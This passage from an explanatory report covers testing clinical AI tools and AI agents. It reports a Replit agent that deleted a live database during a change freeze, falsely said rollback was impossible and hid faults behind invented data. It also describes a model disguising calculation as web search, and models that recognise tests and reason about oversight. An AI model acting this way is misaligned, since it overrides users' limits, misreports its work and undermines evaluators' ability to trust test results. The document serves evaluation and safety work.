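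3. Match the system's inputs to the hospital's own data fields. A blood pressure that ends up in the wrong field can spoil every later result.
4. Run the system on several months of past patients in their natural proportions. Give it only the information that staff had at the time, and report separately the predictions made before anyone had begun tests or treatment.
5. Calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and alerts per shift at several thresholds, for each ward and each main group of patients.
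6. Choose a threshold, then freeze it together with the software version.
7. Run the system silently on live patients until there are enough cases, and compare the results with the limits written down in step 1.

Breaking down the results in step 5 can reveal large differences between groups of patients. At the hospitals near Boston, version 2 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of patients under 34 but about a third of those over 69, using the same threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the prediction-level AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill. A hospital might reasonably use the software in its emergency department but not in intensive care.

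Patel and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold in step 6 by net benefit, which puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. If staff would accept up to ten false alerts to find one true case, each false alert counts as a tenth of a true one. Per 100 patients, Michigan's threshold in the four-site study gives about 2.5 correct flags and 16.3 false ones, so the net benefit is 2.5 − 1.63, or roughly 0.9. If staff would accept only five false alerts, the net benefit is negative (2.5 − 3.3), and the hospital would be better off without the alerts at that threshold. MetroHealth, with about 1.1 correct flags and 3.9 false ones, would still have a positive net benefit. The people who will check the alerts and the managers who pay for their time must decide how many false alerts are acceptable.

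Running the model silently on live cases can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. A laboratory result that seems prompt in those records may have been entered two hours after the blood test. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of diagnostic models, recommends using this stage to measure missing data, delays and the frequency of alerts, while keeping the model unchanged.

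Running the software silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, also keeps it from influencing its own test results. When a doctor sees an alert, they may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks correct partly because it appeared. Wong and colleagues couldn't rule this out because version 2 was already live at their four sites, though the recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A hospital in that position can keep showing the old alerts while it runs the new model silently.

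Before the silent test, nobody knows whether the alerts are worth responding to, and every false one takes a nurse away from someone else. But patients could die during the test if the system flags someone whom doctors have missed and nobody responds, which is a good reason to end the silent period once there is enough evidence. At Mass General Brigham it lasted five and a half months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a smaller example, in which a children's heart service stored predictions of how long patients would stay for 1,052 admissions over six months, without showing the predictions to clinicians.

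Hospitals have little agreed guidance on how to run silent trials. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in how hospitals conduct them and what they measure (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). Two hospitals that both report a successful silent trial may therefore have tested very different things. A silent trial also cannot show whether better predictions help patients, because that depends on what staff do with the predictions.

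### When an organisation has too few cases

Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, an American category of small, mostly rural hospitals. In five and a half months, they together had 11,215 patient visits but only 102 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, and 19 under the quality-reporting definition. With 19 cases, a sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of 22 percentage points. The two hospitals would need about 20 months to collect 370 Sepsis-3 cases together. If they are the same size, each alone would need more than three years to collect that many, and nearly three years to reach the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for retuning.

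Paying for local validation is also difficult. Patel and colleagues tell hospitals to budget for it but don't estimate its cost. Much of the work, such as writing the query that finds sepsis cases, takes about as long for 1,000 patients as for 100,000, so it costs a small hospital far more per patient. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model, it makes little sense for each to write that query from scratch.

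Hospitals can share this work without handing over patient records. In the study of four health systems, each site ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers combined only the results. Swiss university hospitals are building a more permanent system. *ACROSS uses OMOP-CDM and AI to create a unified, multicentric sepsis monitoring system*, by Despraz, Riba Grognuz and colleagues, describes software that converts each hospital's records to a common format so that the hospitals can run the same tools and compare results over a shared network. Small hospitals could form a similar group, perhaps with a university hospital doing the statistics.

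Members risk treating the group's average as their own result. Version 1's pooled AUC was 0.65, but it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across sites, and even hospitals with similar AUCs can need different thresholds. A shared test should therefore publish each site's results, so that a rural hospital can look at results from similar hospitals rather than from a city's main cancer centre.

A small hospital can still check the workload locally, because alerts are much more common than cases. At about 33 patients a day, it would see roughly 1,000 in a month of silent running. If the software flagged 10% of them, the hospital could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points and would have about 100 alerts for a nurse to review. A month of data is too little to show how many cases the software misses. But if the hospital has nobody to check three or four extra patients a day, it can't use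 the software at that threshold.

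## Testing with the people who will use the system

Silent running can't show what staff will do with a system's output. A nurse may ignore a correct alert or act on a false one. With a chatbot, the user also supplies the input and may leave out the most important symptom. A system can therefore perform very differently when people use it than when it is tested alone.

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, had matched specialists on stored photographs. In 2020 Emma Beede and other Google researchers described what they found by watching nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics. Many nurses had to photograph eyes in rooms they couldn't darken, and the software rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Patients whose images were rejected had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see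 nothing wrong, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the journey. Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is sensible, and an accuracy figure based only on gradable images doesn't count it as an error.

### Where conversations with a chatbot fail

The largest gap between how a system performs alone and how it performs with users comes from a study of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios. Participants chose a service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group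 used a search engine or a trusted website.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service, which participants got right about 43% of the time.

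The 94.9% figure also makes the models look better than they were. On their own, they chose the right service in only 56.3% of cases, so even a user who gave them every fact and followed their advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong service. The scoring may also widen the gap, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

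In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, which accounts for about 26 of the 60 percentage points lost. The other 34 were lost because users didn't include the right condition in their final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned another symptom. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the signs of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

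Users were also poor at picking out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

These participants weren't ill. A person with a real headache knows where it hurts and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened. The study can't show whether fear would outweigh those advantages.

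### Why simulated patients did not predict the failures

Recruiting a thousand people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants. Their scores for naming conditions also had no relationship to the real participants' scores, so the simulation did not show which scenarios people would find hard. A developer who used it to decide what to fix could easily have worked on the wrong cases.

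The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right service either in all ten attempts or in none. This is probably because a language model given the whole scenario reports the symptoms fully and in order, so ten runs are like testing one articulate patient ten times. Medical exam questions were no better a guide to how real users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

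The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Today's models are far stronger and may have closed much of the gap if they ask about symptoms the user left out before giving advice, but this has to be tested with people. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that it recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. The test used cases written by clinicians, so it didn't measure what users would have typed or done.

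Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a more encouraging study, in which patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using an AI symptom checker. Symptom checkers usually lead the user through a series of questions, which may prevent some of the omissions in the chatbot conversations. A trial whose registration appears on Syfrah comes closest to repeating the British study. It randomly assigns laypeople to the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their self-diagnoses.

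Medical training doesn't remove the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

### One tool at Penda Health, two kinds of evidence

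Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check the medical record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one comes with advice, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

By testing the tool with clinicians, Penda's staff found several problems that a test of the model's medical knowledge would not have revealed. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians had to click a button for advice in the first version and used it in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward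 to take it back. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next.

Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

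The randomised trial that followed used an almost identical tool with a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Those with it again kept better records, and their odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care, and a missed diagnosis.

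Both results can be true because errors were common at Penda and treatment failures were rare. The first study's figures imply a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and about 55 fewer such errors per 1,000 visits with it. One of the trial's researchers pointed out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients had illnesses that get better whatever the clinician does. If one diagnostic error in 50 led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about one failure per 1,000 visits, reducing the number from 20 to 19. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10.

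The raw percentages are also misleading, because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 24 control patients and 329 patients whose clinicians had the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

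### Who judges the care, and from what

A less comfortable explanation for the gap at Penda is that the reviewers judged care by reading notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will make care look better to reviewers, even if little changes for the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) examined this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by having the same care plans judged in several ways.

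A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, so nobody's care depended on the model. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered many patients laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had never met them rated the plans from the written record.

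The health workers liked the tool. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the feedback helped them provide better care. The academic physicians, who reviewed plans for 59 patients, also thought it helped. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the patients found no significant improvement, either for those 59 or in the main sample, where 64% of the original plans contained an error and the feedback reduced that by about one percentage point. They did notice slightly fewer missing medicines, but also more tests that were unlikely to be useful.

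The laboratory results were mixed. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative. They also ordered 42 more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, which found only two cases. For anaemia, the extra tests found a case less often than testing everyone with relevant symptoms would have. In one visit, the model advised making sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

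Much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians seems to concern high blood pressure. The model often recommended treating it, although the researchers had instructed the model to give it low priority. The academic physicians, who had more training, may have been right to see a long-term benefit, and the physicians on site may have been right that the patient had come about something else or wouldn't keep taking the tablets. The 59 patients weren't typical, because the researchers chose cases where the physician on site had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions.

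| Study | Users' opinion | Judged from written records | Judged closer to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Every clinician surveyed said it improved care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | 3.8% of patients not feeling better, against 4.3% (not significant) |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Clinicians said it made them more thorough | 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan | Treatment failure 2.2%, against 2.0% (not significant) |
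| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Helpful in 95% of visits | Plans with an error down 16 points, in 59 selected patients | Plans with an error down 1 point (not significant) |

In all three studies, the evidence for the tool gets weaker as the measurement gets closer to the patient. If a seller gives a hospital only a satisfaction survey and a review of notes, the hospital should expect a smaller benefit than those results suggest.

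### How to run a test with users

The participants should be the people who will use the system, including night staff, temporary staff and sceptics. A group of volunteers will contain too many enthusiasts. A small first round is enough to find common problems. If a problem affects one user in five, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten users will run into it. For a problem that affects one user in twenty, the chance is only 40%, and raising it to 90% takes about 45 users.

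Once the worst problems are fixed, the hospital can compare staff working as they do now, staff using the system, and the system alone. Bean and colleagues found that people did badly with chatbots, but they needed a control group to learn that people did better without them. Assigning each clinician to one group or the other is usually best, because clinicians apply what they learn from a tool to their next patient. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the first study as clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that caused the alerts.

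Observers should record what the user knew, what they entered, what the system displayed and what the user then did. Comparing these records shows where information went missing and suggests what to change before the next round.

| What observers see | A change to test |
|---|---|
| Users leave out facts they know | The system asks for them before it gives advice |
| The right answer appears, but users choose another | Fewer options, with the signs that distinguish them |
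| Users dismiss correct alerts | Fewer alerts, shown before the user has announced a decision |
| Users accept wrong answers | Users record their own judgement first |
| Users avoid the system | Remove the extra work it causes them |

The hospital should choose its main outcome, and who will judge it, before the test starts. Users' own reports are a poor way to judge it. The health workers in Kano reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but more than half of them said in a final survey that it had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that staff didn't report errors during visits because they would have had to document them.

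Patients' health is the outcome that matters most, but few hospitals can measure a small change in it. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, but only about 350 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70%. Both numbers grow if a few clinicians treat all the patients, because each clinician's decisions tend to be alike. A sensible main outcome for one hospital is therefore the share of correct decisions, judged by someone who has examined the patient and doesn't know whether the system was involved. The hospital should count serious harms separately.

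Early rounds can use written cases and actors. The Kano design, in which a physician treats every patient regardless of the model's advice, then allows a test on real patients, though it requires a second consultation. Even after that, the first patients to rely on the system need close supervision. For example, physicians watched 98 patients' conversations with a Google chatbot from start to finish, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

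A statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, where several of Bean's colleagues work, compares this kind of testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. One objection is that a medicine stays the same, while a model may be replaced within months. The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. But clinicians' workload and habits change more slowly than the software. A hospital could run one large test, then repeat a small one whenever the developer changes the model, using the same cases and measuring the same outcome.

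### When a human reviewer is a real safeguard

Having a person check everything the AI produces only helps if that person notices the errors, and people often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 12 of the 40 test cases had wrong ones, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary practice.

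Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the persuasive sources may have accompanied the harder questions.

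The study's counts also show how well the physicians guarded against the assistant's errors. The assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of those correctly on their own and kept the correct answer in 31, so they stopped about a third of the assistant's errors. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the assistant was right. The assistant alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who used it.

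On their own, the physicians correctly answered 73% of the questions the assistant got right, but only 52% of those it got wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's. The cases that most need checking may well be the ones reviewers also find hard. These results aren't a good reason to remove the physician, though, because the questions were multiple-choice, and a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and notice what nobody wrote down.

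A hospital also cannot rely on explanations to solve this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its misleading answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check.

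Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. In the Penda trial, an expert panel judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 716. In Kano, 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the recommendations that health workers followed. The health workers chose only about five percentage points better than chance, as did the members of the public who used chatbots.

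A reviewer is a safeguard only if they have information the system lacks, enough time to use it and the authority to overrule the system. Time is the easiest of these to check. A clinician who reviews 200 outputs a day at 30 seconds each spends 100 minutes on review. If a proper check takes three minutes, the same outputs need ten hours, so the clinician is approving most of them without a proper check.

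Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's answer is a useful precaution, but the physicians in the skin disease study did that and still gave up correct answers. It works better if a second person decides whenever the reviewer and the system disagree. In that study, the second person would have settled at least 219 of the 736 decisions (30%). A hospital that can't do this for every case could do it only for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

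The most direct check is to plant errors in a simulated session. The hospital mixes 50 wrong outputs into a much larger number of correct ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The planted errors should be rare and plausible, and should come late in the session, when reviewers have begun to trust the system. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, about 1% of cases still go wrong. If they catch only a third, as in the skin disease study, about 3.3% go wrong, and the hospital should use that figure in its safety case.

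## Testing language models and agents under realistic conditions

A reviewer can catch an error only if the system waits for approval, but many AI agents send messages, pay refunds or change files without it. An organisation therefore has to find out how these agents fail before connecting them to live systems. Language models make this testing harder because the same request can produce different results, and because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in real use.

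### Running the same task again

A language model usually picks each word partly at random. Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but results still vary because of tiny rounding differences that depend on things like how busy the server is. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever the model allowed it and still found low consistency in all 15 models they tested.

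Their example is an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. If the customer is entitled to the money, the success rate p is 60% and the consistency score, (2p − 1)², is 0.04. An agent with a 90% success rate scores 0.64, but it would still wrongly refuse about 100 of 1,000 customers with identical valid claims, and the airline would struggle to explain why it had paid the others.

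Five runs make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 for consistency, but five runs can't split evenly, so it scores 0.2 on average. With 20 runs, the average falls to 0.05. A deployer comparing two agents should therefore run both the same number of times.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

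| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Low in every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Reword the request, rename data fields, make tools fail | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats, but rewording still caused failures |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Average confidence now matches results better, but is a poor guide to which tasks failed |
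| Safety | Have a language model check the record of each run against a list of rules | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest breach |

The predictability result matters most to an organisation that wants people to check only the doubtful cases. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to check. For most models on τ-bench, sorting tasks by stated confidence worked no better than sorting them at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

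Reliability improved slightly over two years of releases, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. One possible reason is that an airline agent in τ-bench has a short list of permitted actions, while a GAIA agent on the open web can misread a reworded question and spend twenty steps searching for the wrong thing. If so, a deployer can make an agent somewhat more reliable by giving it fewer tools and a narrower task, much as a hospital does with a robot by keeping it on one route.

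The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest, and the airline test is small. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so by the rule of three, even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, or higher if runs of the same task tend to fail together. An organisation can't infer its own agent's reliability from these benchmarks, but it can apply the same procedure to its own work by running fifty typical tasks several times each, rewording them as different staff might, and switching off a tool halfway through.

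How good an agent's test results need to be depends on how it will be used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unattended.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, spent 12 days building software with a Replit agent that writes and runs programs from plain instructions. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes, Tom's Hardware reported. The agent then replied, wrongly, that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone who had relied on the agent's account would have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin also complained that the agent had hidden faults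 behind invented data and reports, NDTV reported.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. Withholding a permission limits the harm even when an agent ignores its instructions, which only make a disaster less likely.

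Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning, for example if testers had reworded the instruction not to delete anything and checked whether the agent still obeyed. They did not test Replit's agent, and such a test can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent deletes a database in one session out of 1,000, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 test sessions without deleting one.

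Testing the limits on an agent's access is quicker than waiting for the agent to make a mistake. On a copy of the system, an engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete the database. If the attempt succeeds, the agent has too much access, however well it has behaved so far. The engineer should then restore the copy from a backup and time how long that takes. Unlike a record of good behaviour, the result of the deletion test still holds if the developer replaces the model, as long as nobody changes the permissions.

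Barriers limit what an agent can do. If it can only read a database, someone else must make any repairs. Barriers also don't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as paying a refund to the wrong customer, but the organisation can cap the loss. With a limit of £50 per refund and 100 refunds a day, the agent can't lose more than £5,000 before somebody checks the day's accounts.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

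The developer of a popular chatbot can test a new model more realistically than any buyer can, because it has records of what people asked the previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that uses these records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, divides the method into five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, strip out identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. This removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
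2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs, and treat that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the actual rates with the forecast.

The last step distinguishes the method from most safety testing because it can publicly show that a forecast was wrong. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they pre-registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about tools, before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating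 deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models studied. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

OpenAI's usual tests reuse prompts that provoked bad replies in the past. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times (92%), compared with 7 times (54%) for the usual tests, which is about what chance would give. With only 13 cases, the simulation's exact accuracy remains uncertain.

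For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It is therefore most useful for categories whose rates have changed, but nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted jump is real or produced by the simulation.

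The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, such as the way tools respond. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. An automated search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, though the researchers showed this only in hindsight, from a single example.

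The same graders produced both the forecast and the later count, so agreement between the two does not prove that either is right. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and real misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000. The measured rate would be about 110 per 100,000, of which only 10 are real. If real misbehaviour doubled, the measured rate would rise only to about 120. OpenAI's graders must wrongly flag far fewer replies than this in some categories, since the measured rates there were below 2 per 100,000. A deployer that builds its own grader should still have people check a sample of the replies it flags and of those it passes.

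### What the replay leaves out

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day could produce 500 cases daily at that rate. Developers therefore still need to look for rare but severe failures through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the worst behaviour.

Past conversations may also differ from future ones, because a new tool, a news event or a more capable model can lead people to make new kinds of requests. A more immediate problem for organisations is that the main study's sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A hospital that uses such a product to summarise attached records would get a forecast based on other people's chats.

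Outsiders can run a rougher version of this test without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public chats, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use this method to spot large differences between models, but not to certify that a model's rate of misbehavior is low.

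A deployer can also test a model on its users' past requests, if it has the right to reuse them. If a developer announced a new model for a hospital's patient chatbot, the hospital could run 3,000 past messages through the old and new versions and have staff grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Finding no serious errors in the new version's 3,000 replies would support a serious error rate below one in 1,000. The test would miss what happens later in a conversation, because a real patient might respond differently to the new version's reply.

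Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's staff. At first, a second model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to other services. A stronger model might find differences that this one missed.

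### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters because a model that behaves well only in tests will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, their term for thoughts about how someone might check or score its work.

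| Material | Labelled as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the model mislabelled came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

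A test can still be valid when the model recognises it. A model that identifies a mathematics problem as a benchmark still has to solve it, and models seldom reasoned about oversight while doing so. Recognition is a greater risk in tests of honesty or obedience, because the model may be able to work out which behaviour will score well. These tests prompted by far the most reasoning about oversight.

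The labels also come from a direct question, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one otherwise. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Such counts are probably minimums, because a model can leave steps out of its written reasoning. Even when a model writes that it may be in a test, this does not prove that it would have acted differently in real use.

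Organisations can check their own tests in a similar way by mixing 50 test cases with 50 real requests, removing file names and dates that reveal the answer, and asking a capable model to sort them. A score near 50% suggests that the cases look realistic, though with 100 items the margin of error is about ten percentage points. If the model gets 90 right, its explanations may show what to change. The most common giveaways are likely to be patients called John Smith, perfect spelling and requests that contain every necessary fact. Real users seldom supply all the necessary facts, as the British study of medical chatbots found.

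### Singapore's tests of whole applications

A hospital or bank uses a model as part of an application that also includes instructions, documents, databases, access rights and other software, any of which can fail. Between February and May 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 deployers of such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, required an outside firm to test each application as a whole, and its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the results. All but one of the applications were already in use, at least by selected users.

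The participants rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content. A public test can't show whether a bank's chatbot answers correctly from that bank's own documents. However, 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most testers ran a few hundred cases. An application that passed all 300 cases in a test could still have a failure rate of 1%. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

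Deciding what counted as a good answer was harder than running the tests. "Faithfulness", a common measure for summaries, can mean that the source supports every statement, or only that the source contradicts none. A summary that adds an allergy the patient's record doesn't mention fails the stricter definition but may pass the looser one. A general quality score can also give every fact equal weight, even though one wrong number may make a medical summary useless.

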